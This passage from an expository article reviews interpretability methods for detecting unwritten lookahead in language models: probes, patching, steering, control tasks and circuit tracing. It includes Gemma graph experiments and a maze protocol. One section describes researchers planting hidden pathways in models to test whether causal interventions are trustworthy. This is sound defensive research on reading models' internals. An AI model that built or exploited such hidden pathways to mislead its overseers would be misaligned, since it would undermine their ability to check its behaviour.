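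Reruns from before the word "loss" often ended in the correct answer, but reruns from after it rarely did. The team also tried to push the model towards "3% profit" by adding a vector to its hidden states. This worked fairly well before the model wrote "loss" but almost never afterward. The model therefore seems to have kept "3% profit" available as an answer until it wrote that word.

They next trained linear probes to predict the whole spread of final answers from the hidden state at a single token. The error was a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, with zero for a perfect match. On ten problems, it averaged 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. But when the probes used a different model's hidden states for the same text, those of Gemma 2 2B, the error was still only 0.19. Most of the information was therefore in the text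 already written. The remaining gap might reflect information about Llama's options that only its own hidden states contain, or only that Gemma is smaller and processes the text less well. The team tested the probes on held-out tokens, and nearby tokens share most of their context, so these errors are probably lower than they would be on new problems.

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) reran four reasoning models from the end of each sentence of reasoning to estimate how likely a behaviour was, such as complying with a harmful request. On new prompts, linear probes predicted with 64% to 91% accuracy which of two behaviours was more likely. The researchers did not test how well another model could predict the behaviour from the same text, so the probes may partly rely on what the written reasoning already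 suggested.

Both studies concern how likely each outcome is, not the path that leads to it. A model could be 60% likely to answer "profit" without representing any of the steps it would write before that answer. To find out whether a model represents a path it doesn't take, a researcher has to test for a particular step on that path.

### A probe that lost to a simple text reader

Sion set out to do this with a general-purpose model. Each prompt describes a graph with two possible first moves, A and B. Each move leads through its own chain of arbitrarily named states to a reward. The model has to answer "A" or "B" with no explanation, so neither path appears in the output.

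Failing to find the unchosen path in a model would mean little if the model couldn't do the task, so Sion first screened several models. On graphs two steps deep, Qwen3-4B chose correctly 56% of the time, Qwen3-32B 61% and OLMo-3.1-32B 55%, all close to guessing. Gemma-4-31B-it got all 40 right, then all of another 60. On graphs four steps deep, it got 48 out of 60.

Sion planned to probe for the last state on the unchosen path. But in all 300 pilot graphs, one could find that state by looking for the smallest reward in the prompt, without following any path. The final test therefore probed for the second of the four states on that path. For example, if A is the better move and B leads to "fen", then "wug", then two more states, the probe has to pick out "wug".

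The probe reads the hidden state z at the last token before the answer and gives each of six candidate names c a score,

s(c) = zᵀ U Vᵀ e(c),

where e(c) is the vector the model assigns to the name before reading any context, and U and V are matrices the probe learns. It has the same form as the probe that predicted moves in Leela. Each test used a pair of graphs with different unchosen paths but the same best move, and the probe had to be right on both. Random guessing would manage this in 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36 of pairs, or 2.8%.

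Sion fixed the probe and the standard for success in advance and opened the test data only once. The probe was right on about 6 of 293 pairs (2.0%), while a simple baseline was right on about 57 (19.5%). This baseline used seven features of the text and the model's choice of A or B. It did not use the model's hidden states or trace a path from one state to the next. The probe had to beat four baselines but clearly beat only one, which had scored zero.

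The result is better evidence about the probe than about Gemma. In later checks on other data, the same kind of probe couldn't even identify the first state on the path Gemma chose, although the prompt includes it explicitly. The vector for an arbitrary name, taken out of context, evidently gave the probe too little information.

### Finding the path by elimination

Sion then replaced each name's context-free vector with the model's hidden state at that name in the prompt. The new probe did much better, finding the second state on the unchosen path in up to 82% of single graphs and in both graphs of about 69% of pairs.

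However, each graph has only two states at the second step. Suppose they are "dax" on A's path and "wug" on B's. If Gemma is about to choose A, it may well represent "dax", and a probe that detects "dax" can output "wug" by elimination. To measure how well elimination works, Sion built a decoder that identifies the chosen state and picks the other. It was right on 81.8% of pairs, compared with 68.8% for the probe that decoded the unchosen state directly.

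Gemma may still have had separate information about "wug", but no score on this task could show that it did, and adding more graphs wouldn't help. A T-maze experiment would have the same problem if a decoder only had to name the arm the rat won't enter, since anything that reveals the chosen arm also reveals the other one.

### Two worlds with the same choice

The repaired design adds a fork to the unchosen path. Suppose B leads to "fen", which branches into one chain through "wug" and another through "zop". In the first world, the "wug" chain reaches a reward and the "zop" chain is a dead end, and in the second world these outcomes are swapped. A is the better move in both worlds, and its path is the same. The probe has to predict which name leads to the reward, and information about A's path doesn't help.

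The hidden states at the two names could still reveal the answer. To prevent this, Sion put the relevant mentions of "wug" and "zop" before the first line that differs between the worlds. A model like Gemma reads from left to right, so a later line can't affect its hidden state at an earlier token. Sion checked 1,000 pairs and confirmed that the hidden states at these names were bit-for-bit identical between the worlds.

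Now consider a decoder that receives only the model's choice, the two names and the hidden states at those names.

1. All of this information is the same in both worlds.
2. A decoder that follows a fixed rule must therefore give the same answer in both, such as "wug".
3. The correct answer is "wug" in the first world and "zop" in the second.
4. The decoder can be right in at most one of the two, so its accuracy over equal numbers of both worlds can't exceed 0.5.

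Guessing doesn't get around this limit. If the decoder answers "wug" with probability p and "zop" otherwise, it is right with probability p in the first world and 1 − p in the second, so its average accuracy is ½.

An accuracy above 0.5 therefore requires information from after the lines that differ, such as the hidden state just before the answer. Such accuracy still wouldn't prove that the model looked ahead, because the hidden state might contain a general summary of the rules, or the model might have worked backwards from the reward.

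Sion also corrected the scoring method before recording any data. The original plan was to count the pairs with both answers right and compare their share with 25%. But a probe that changes its answer between the two worlds for a reason unrelated to the reward would get both right in half the pairs and both wrong in the other half, so it would score 50% with no useful information. In simulations of such a probe, the original rule produced a false discovery every time. The new score is accuracy on single worlds, averaged within each family of related graphs.

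The first run was inconclusive because the probe failed a basic sensitivity check. Sion then collected more data and chose a new layer using only that check, without looking at results for the unchosen path.

| What the probe had to find | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The first state on the chosen path, from 12 names | 0.08 | 0.886 |
| The name that leads to the reward on the chosen path | 0.50 | 0.756 |
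| The same on the unchosen path, with identical hidden states at the names | 0.50 | 0.521 |
| The same on the unchosen path, with hidden states at the names that could differ | 0.50 | 0.703 |

The main test, in the third row, covers 141 families, and its accuracy of 0.521 is not clearly better than chance (p = 0.18). In the fourth row, the lines that differ come before the names, so the hidden states at the names can reflect them. A decoder that used only those states scored 0.445, so the probe's success in this row seems to depend on combining them with the hidden state before the answer. The model's activity as a whole therefore contains information about the unchosen path, but the main test did not detect it in the last hidden state alone.

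### How small a signal could the test miss?

A rough calculation shows what the main test could have found. If each of the 141 families were one independent decision, the standard error at chance would be √(0.25/141) ≈ 0.042. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, the true accuracy would have to be about

0.5 + (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.042 ≈ 0.62.

A probe that decoded the right answer in a quarter of the worlds and performed at chance in the rest would have an accuracy of 0.625, so a much weaker signal could easily go unnoticed.

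The real test was probably more sensitive than this, because many families contributed more than one world. Sion reports a 95% interval of 0.480 to 0.557, which implies a standard error of about 0.02 and lowers the threshold to about 0.56. An accuracy of 0.56 corresponds to reading the answer in about one world in eight. Sion estimates that even a new test with 600 families would have only about a 35% chance of detecting a true accuracy close to the observed 0.52, and decided not to run one.

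The test is therefore good evidence against a strong signal of the kind this probe can read. If the unchosen path had been as readable as the chosen one, the probe would almost certainly have found it. Accuracy for the chosen path was 0.712 in the 26 families where the hidden states at the names on that path were also identical. This suggests that the probe can read the path Gemma takes more easily than the one it does not take. But Sion made this comparison after seeing the main results, on a small group of families that met different conditions, so it should be tested in a new experiment.

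### Why the two studies don't settle it

Sion sets out four tests in an "evidence matrix", which records what each kind of experiment can show. The two studies leave most of its cells empty.

| Test | What success would show | *Internal Planning in Language Models* | Sion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the unchosen path and keep the choice the same | The signal follows that path | Not run | No clear signal in the main test |
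| Compare with simpler ways to recover the path | Those shortcuts don't explain the signal | Rules out storing the prompt, but not working back from the goal | Rules out elimination and the hidden states at the names |
| Vary how much search the task needs and track the internal changes | The activity fits a particular kind of computation | Not run | Not run |
| Alter the representation and observe the choice | The representation affects the choice | Not run | Not run |

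At most, then, the studies are evidence about the content claim. Their results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models, tasks and measurements. The positive result comes from small networks trained on millions of these puzzles, where both routes were correct, while the negative result comes from a general-purpose model that had to reject one route as worse. Ustaomeroglu's team summarised activity over the whole prompt, whereas Sion's main test depended on the hidden state at the prompt's last token.

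That last difference may matter most. To choose between A and B, Gemma only needs to compute which one leads to the larger reward. It could follow B's path through "wug" while reading the prompt but keep only B's reward in the last hidden state. In Sion's earlier task, a simple probe could read the difference between the two rewards well from the hidden states. A model could therefore compare both paths step by step and still fail the main test if it finished before the last token.

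## Which methods can reveal lookahead that a model does not write down?

Patching an earlier token might have caught a comparison that Sion's probe at the last token missed, but patching also has weaknesses. The table compares seven methods. Lindsey and colleagues used feature-level circuit tracing to find "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Method | What it requires | Claim it can support | Known false positives | Known misses |
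|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A defined future to read, and labelled examples | Content | The probe works out the answer itself | Information at another layer or token, or in another format |
| Sweep test over ticks | A readable map and several ticks before the choice | Content, with weak evidence of computation | Noise-driven replay, or a drift that every run shares | Plans that grow from both ends or along several paths at once |
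| Mutual information | Many runs, and a way to compress the hidden states | Content, on average | By-products of working back from the goal | Whatever the compression discards, and any single choice |
| Activation patching | Pairs of inputs that differ in one respect | Guidance, and computation if changing one step changes the next | The copied activity carries something else, or sets off a pathway the network doesn't normally use | Effects that need several components to change together |
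| Steering | Examples of two contrasting futures | Guidance | A strong push changes the output whatever it represents | Futures that one added vector can't change |
| Feature-level circuit tracing | A second model trained to reproduce the first | All three, in single examples | Features that also stand for something else, or hand-picked examples | Whatever the features leave out |
| Varying the compute allowed | A network that can run for longer before it acts | Computation, indirectly | Extra time helps for another reason | Lookahead that finishes early |

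### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for probes that are too capable. Their probes used a language model's hidden states to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels. In a second task, which they call a control task, the probes had to predict a random label fixed for each word in the vocabulary, so that "rabbit" might always be number 17. The model's training would not lead it to represent these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its part-of-speech accuracy minus its control-task accuracy.

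A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26 points. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real labels, but the neural network could have scored almost as well by memorising them.

A control task works only if it targets the shortcut a probe might take. If every maze uses newly invented names, a probe can't memorise that "wug" means food. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) makes a similar argument about probes for counting letters, and tests those probes on words outside their training data.

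Position in the sequence is a more likely shortcut in a search for sweeps. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along a state is. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. A stricter one shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it. A sweep test could likewise shuffle labels within each tick. A probe that did no better than this control would be detecting the time rather than the place.

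Even so, a probe can pass both controls by reconstructing its answer from traces of the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode a property. I think this standard is too weak for lookahead, because selectivity measures memorisation and the prompt already determines every path. *Excess Separability* (2026) also requires comparing the probe with the strongest classifier that uses only surface features of the text. Sion made a comparison of this kind, and the text baseline easily beat the probe.

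### Does the network use what it holds?

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe predicted tense from a network trained on this version with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

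Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. When the team started from random vectors instead, accuracy for a similar network fell to about 61%. A large language model learns far more from its general training, so it may well contain information about a maze that does not affect its choice.

A removal test checks whether a network uses the information in its hidden states. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) train a linear probe for some property, remove the directions the probe uses from the hidden states, and train a new probe on what remains. They repeat this until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label, then run the rest of the network and measure how much its performance drops.

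In the language model BERT, deleting information about parts of speech lowered the accuracy of word prediction from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so most of the damage depended on which directions were deleted. Giving the model back the part-of-speech labels and retraining its output stage restored performance, which helps to rule out that the deletion had removed something else the model needed.

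Phrase boundaries gave the opposite result. A probe identified where phrases start with 85% accuracy, but deleting this information did not reduce the model's accuracy. In that test, the input included the word the model had to predict. When the team hid the word, the same kind of deletion lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 for deleting random directions. So whether a network uses a piece of information can depend on the task.

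Many later studies delete only the direction that a probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. Suppose a network stores the same fact y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second copy. If the network also uses the second copy, its behaviour won't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it doesn't need the fact.

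In small networks that tracked the depth of nested brackets, deleting one direction reduced task accuracy by about a third, yet a refitted probe could still read the depth as well as before. The deletion therefore did damage by disturbing one format of the information, and didn't show how the networks would perform without the information. When Jiang deleted everything a linear probe could read, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their original accuracy, while random deletions of the same size reduced accuracy by less than 3%. The layer where a probe read best was several blocks later than the layer where deletion did the most damage, so probe scores alone don't show where to intervene. Deleting what a linear probe can read also can't remove information that a network stores in a nonlinear form.

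### When an intervention works for the wrong reason

Patching and steering assume that the network could have produced the altered activity by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this assumption fails. Suppose a network's natural hidden states all lie within a circle of radius 1. If a researcher combines the first coordinate of one natural state, (1, 0), with the second coordinate of another, (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, √2 ≈ 1.41 from its centre.

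The team found similar departures in real models when they added average differences between two kinds of input, as in steering, and when they rebuilt hidden states from features. Some experiments go much further. For example, Grant and colleagues point out that Lindsey's team multiplied some feature values by up to 15.

A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. But it might activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, and which produces the answer the researcher expected. She would think the result confirmed a mechanism that doesn't normally operate.

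Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such cases to test how well researchers could spot them. They added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary prompt in the test but could become active during an intervention. Switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

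In one task, the model had to continue a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she". Two common measures of how far the altered state lay from natural ones did worse than guessing at picking out the successes that relied on planted pathways. A better test limits every later unit to the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's decision survives. This test worked well when the pathway pushed single units out of range, but was unreliable when each unit stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural.

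The risk was greatest when a program searched for whatever change produced the desired answer. In the "he" or "she" task, 81% to 100% of that method's successes ran mainly through the planted pathways that pushed units out of range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed this kind of dependence. The figure was about 30% for Qwen2.5-7B in one grammar task, when Liu and Chen barred the search from using the directions most likely to be genuine. Simple patching between similar prompts therefore seems safer than an optimised search, though the check can't detect every unnatural pathway.

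As controls in the rhyme experiments, Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state of the rhyming word with zeros or with a hidden state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither replacement produced the new rhyme more than occasionally, so their main result wasn't due to disruption in general. Steering gave the same pattern across the three largest models. But they acknowledge that the state at Gemma's line break might affect the rhyme only when someone inserts it. Removing that state could test this.

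Ma and Rui also nearly missed the attention heads that carry the rhyme. Patching any one head at the line break had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none, but patching five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. A search that tests one component at a time can therefore miss a mechanism that several components share.

Circuit tracing can follow such shared effects, but Ma and Rui say it effectively requires a second training run. The method also traces a model that only approximates the original, so a researcher still has to test each important link in the original network.

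A selective intervention changes one represented future and leaves everything else as it would be in some ordinary run. The new activity is best copied, at its natural strength, from a real run that differs only in that future. Probes should confirm that the intended future changed and that other readable properties did not. A change of the same size with irrelevant content should have little effect. The network should also switch to the particular action that suits the new future, because almost any damage can make it stop choosing the old one.

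### Searching without a map

Most of these methods start with a guess about what the network represents, and they find very little when the guess is wrong, such as the guess that a Sokoban network represents a list of moves. An unsupervised detector instead learns its categories from the network's activity.

A hidden Markov model, which neuroscientists have also used to analyse replay, is one example. It learns a small number of categories, what activity each tends to produce, and how often one category follows another. The probability of a series of hidden states h₁…h_T is

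P(h₁…h_T) = Σ p(z₁) p(h₁ | z₁) ∏ₜ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) p(hₜ | zₜ),

where z₁…z_T are the categories, the product runs from the second tick to the last, and the sum covers every possible series of categories.

A researcher could fit this model to an agent's activity as it walks through a maze, without labelling positions, then apply it to the ticks at a fork. Suppose the model learns three categories in a row, with a 0.8 chance of moving to the next and a 0.1 chance of moving back. The order 1, 2, 3 then has a transition probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the reverse order has 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If both orders are equally likely to begin and fit the activity equally well, the first is 64 times as likely under the model. If the ticks at the fork fit the learned transitions much better than scrambled transitions, they repeat the order of the walk.

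The detector finds order but doesn't show what the categories mean. They could stand for places, or for stages that every run passes through. The detector would also flag noise-driven replay. Because it is built for one category at a time, it would work poorly on the parallel search in Sokoban. A researcher could learn more about the categories by closing a door in the maze and checking which of them change.

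None of the language-model experiments in the earlier sections used a hidden Markov model in this way. *Internal Planning in Language Models* comes closest, because its method learns codes without labels. But the method assigns one code to the activity over a whole prompt, so it doesn't detect a series of internal steps. The researchers use the mutual information only to compare conditions, not as a direct measure of planning.

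Ordinary language models have no ticks, so the best model for trying a sequence detector would be one that takes hidden steps before it answers.

### One maze in seven steps

Suppose such a model can take up to eight ticks before it answers. The prompt describes a maze of rooms with invented names. The left door leads to "fen", which opens onto "wug" and "zop". Wug leads to three pellets of food and zop to an empty room. The right door leads through "dax" to five pellets. The model must answer with only "left" or "right". The amounts of food and the better side vary from maze to maze, so the model cannot infer the answer from any single number.

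1. Check competence. On 200 new mazes, guessing would score 50% with a standard error of 3.5 points. Simple rules, such as taking the door that the prompt mentions first, should also be right only half the time. If the model scores near 50%, the researcher should stop, because finding no lookahead would mean little. A high score shows only that the model is worth examining.

2. Fix the target. She decides in advance to look for the room that leads to food on the left, and stops the model after each tick to see when it settles on an answer. If it settles at tick 5, she uses the first four. If it has settled before tick 1, the ticks can't explain the choice and she has to look at the prompt's tokens instead. The probe should also be able to find an easier target, such as dax. In Sion's experiments, accuracy on an easy target rose from 0.39 with about 218 training graphs to 0.75 with about 852,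 and to 0.89 after a further expansion. Failure on the easy target makes the whole result inconclusive.

3. Match the worlds. In a second version, wug and zop swap roles while the better door and its path stay the same, with the prompt arranged as in Sion's repaired design. If the probe's answer follows the swap, the model holds information about the path it doesn't take. If the answer doesn't follow but the probe finds dax, any signal is probably weak or somewhere else.

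4. Set the null. Chance is 50% for each version of the maze. For a sweep, the decoded rooms should fit their own maze better than another one, and the probe should beat labels shuffled within each tick. She also runs the test on a network that only replays noise and on one built to look ahead. If the first passes or the second fails, she has to repair the test. If both behave as expected and the model passes, it holds rooms in order, but it may not use one to work out the next.

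5. Vary the need for planning. She compares short and long arms, keeping the prompts equally long by adding irrelevant rooms. Suppose that going from two ticks to eight raises accuracy from 95% to 96% on short arms and from 60% to 90% on long ones. The extra 29 points on long arms would suggest a computation that grows with the path. An equal gain on both would suggest a more general benefit. No gain could mean that the model doesn't look ahead or that it finishes early. Bush and colleagues compared versions of their Sokoban agent from early in training. The versions whose plans were easiest to read also gained most from extra time, although both could simply have improved with practice.

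6. Include forced choices. After the same description, the prompt now tells the model to answer "right". Because this instruction comes last, the hidden states for the maze itself don't change. If the left-hand path is just as readable in the later ticks, the model may trace paths automatically, much as rats' sweeps alternate at corners with only one way to go. If the path fades while dax stays readable, the signal depends on having a choice to make. This would fit deliberation, but the model might also just be paying less attention to the maze.

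7. Intervene. She now uses a version with seven pellets beyond wug, where the model goes left and appears to represent fen, wug and the food at ticks 1, 2 and 3. At tick 2, she replaces wug with zop, using activity from another maze in which zop leads to a room called "lim". In the present maze, zop leads to the empty room, so a model that works out each step from the last should represent the empty room at tick 3 and then go right.

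| What tick 3 represents after the change | Answer | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The empty room | Right | The model works out the path step by step, and the result guides its choice |
| The empty room | Left | It works out the path, but its choice depends on something else |
| Lim | Either | The patch brought the other maze's path with it, so this isn't evidence of step-by-step computation |
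| The food | Left | Tick 3 does not depend on the room at tick 2 |
| The food | Right | The patch changed the answer by another route |

A similar change can test whether the rejected path matters. In the original maze, where the model goes right, the researcher would copy in activity that represents seven pellets on the left instead of three. If the model compares the two amounts, it should switch to the left. When the prompt contains just an instruction to answer "right", the same patch should have no effect.
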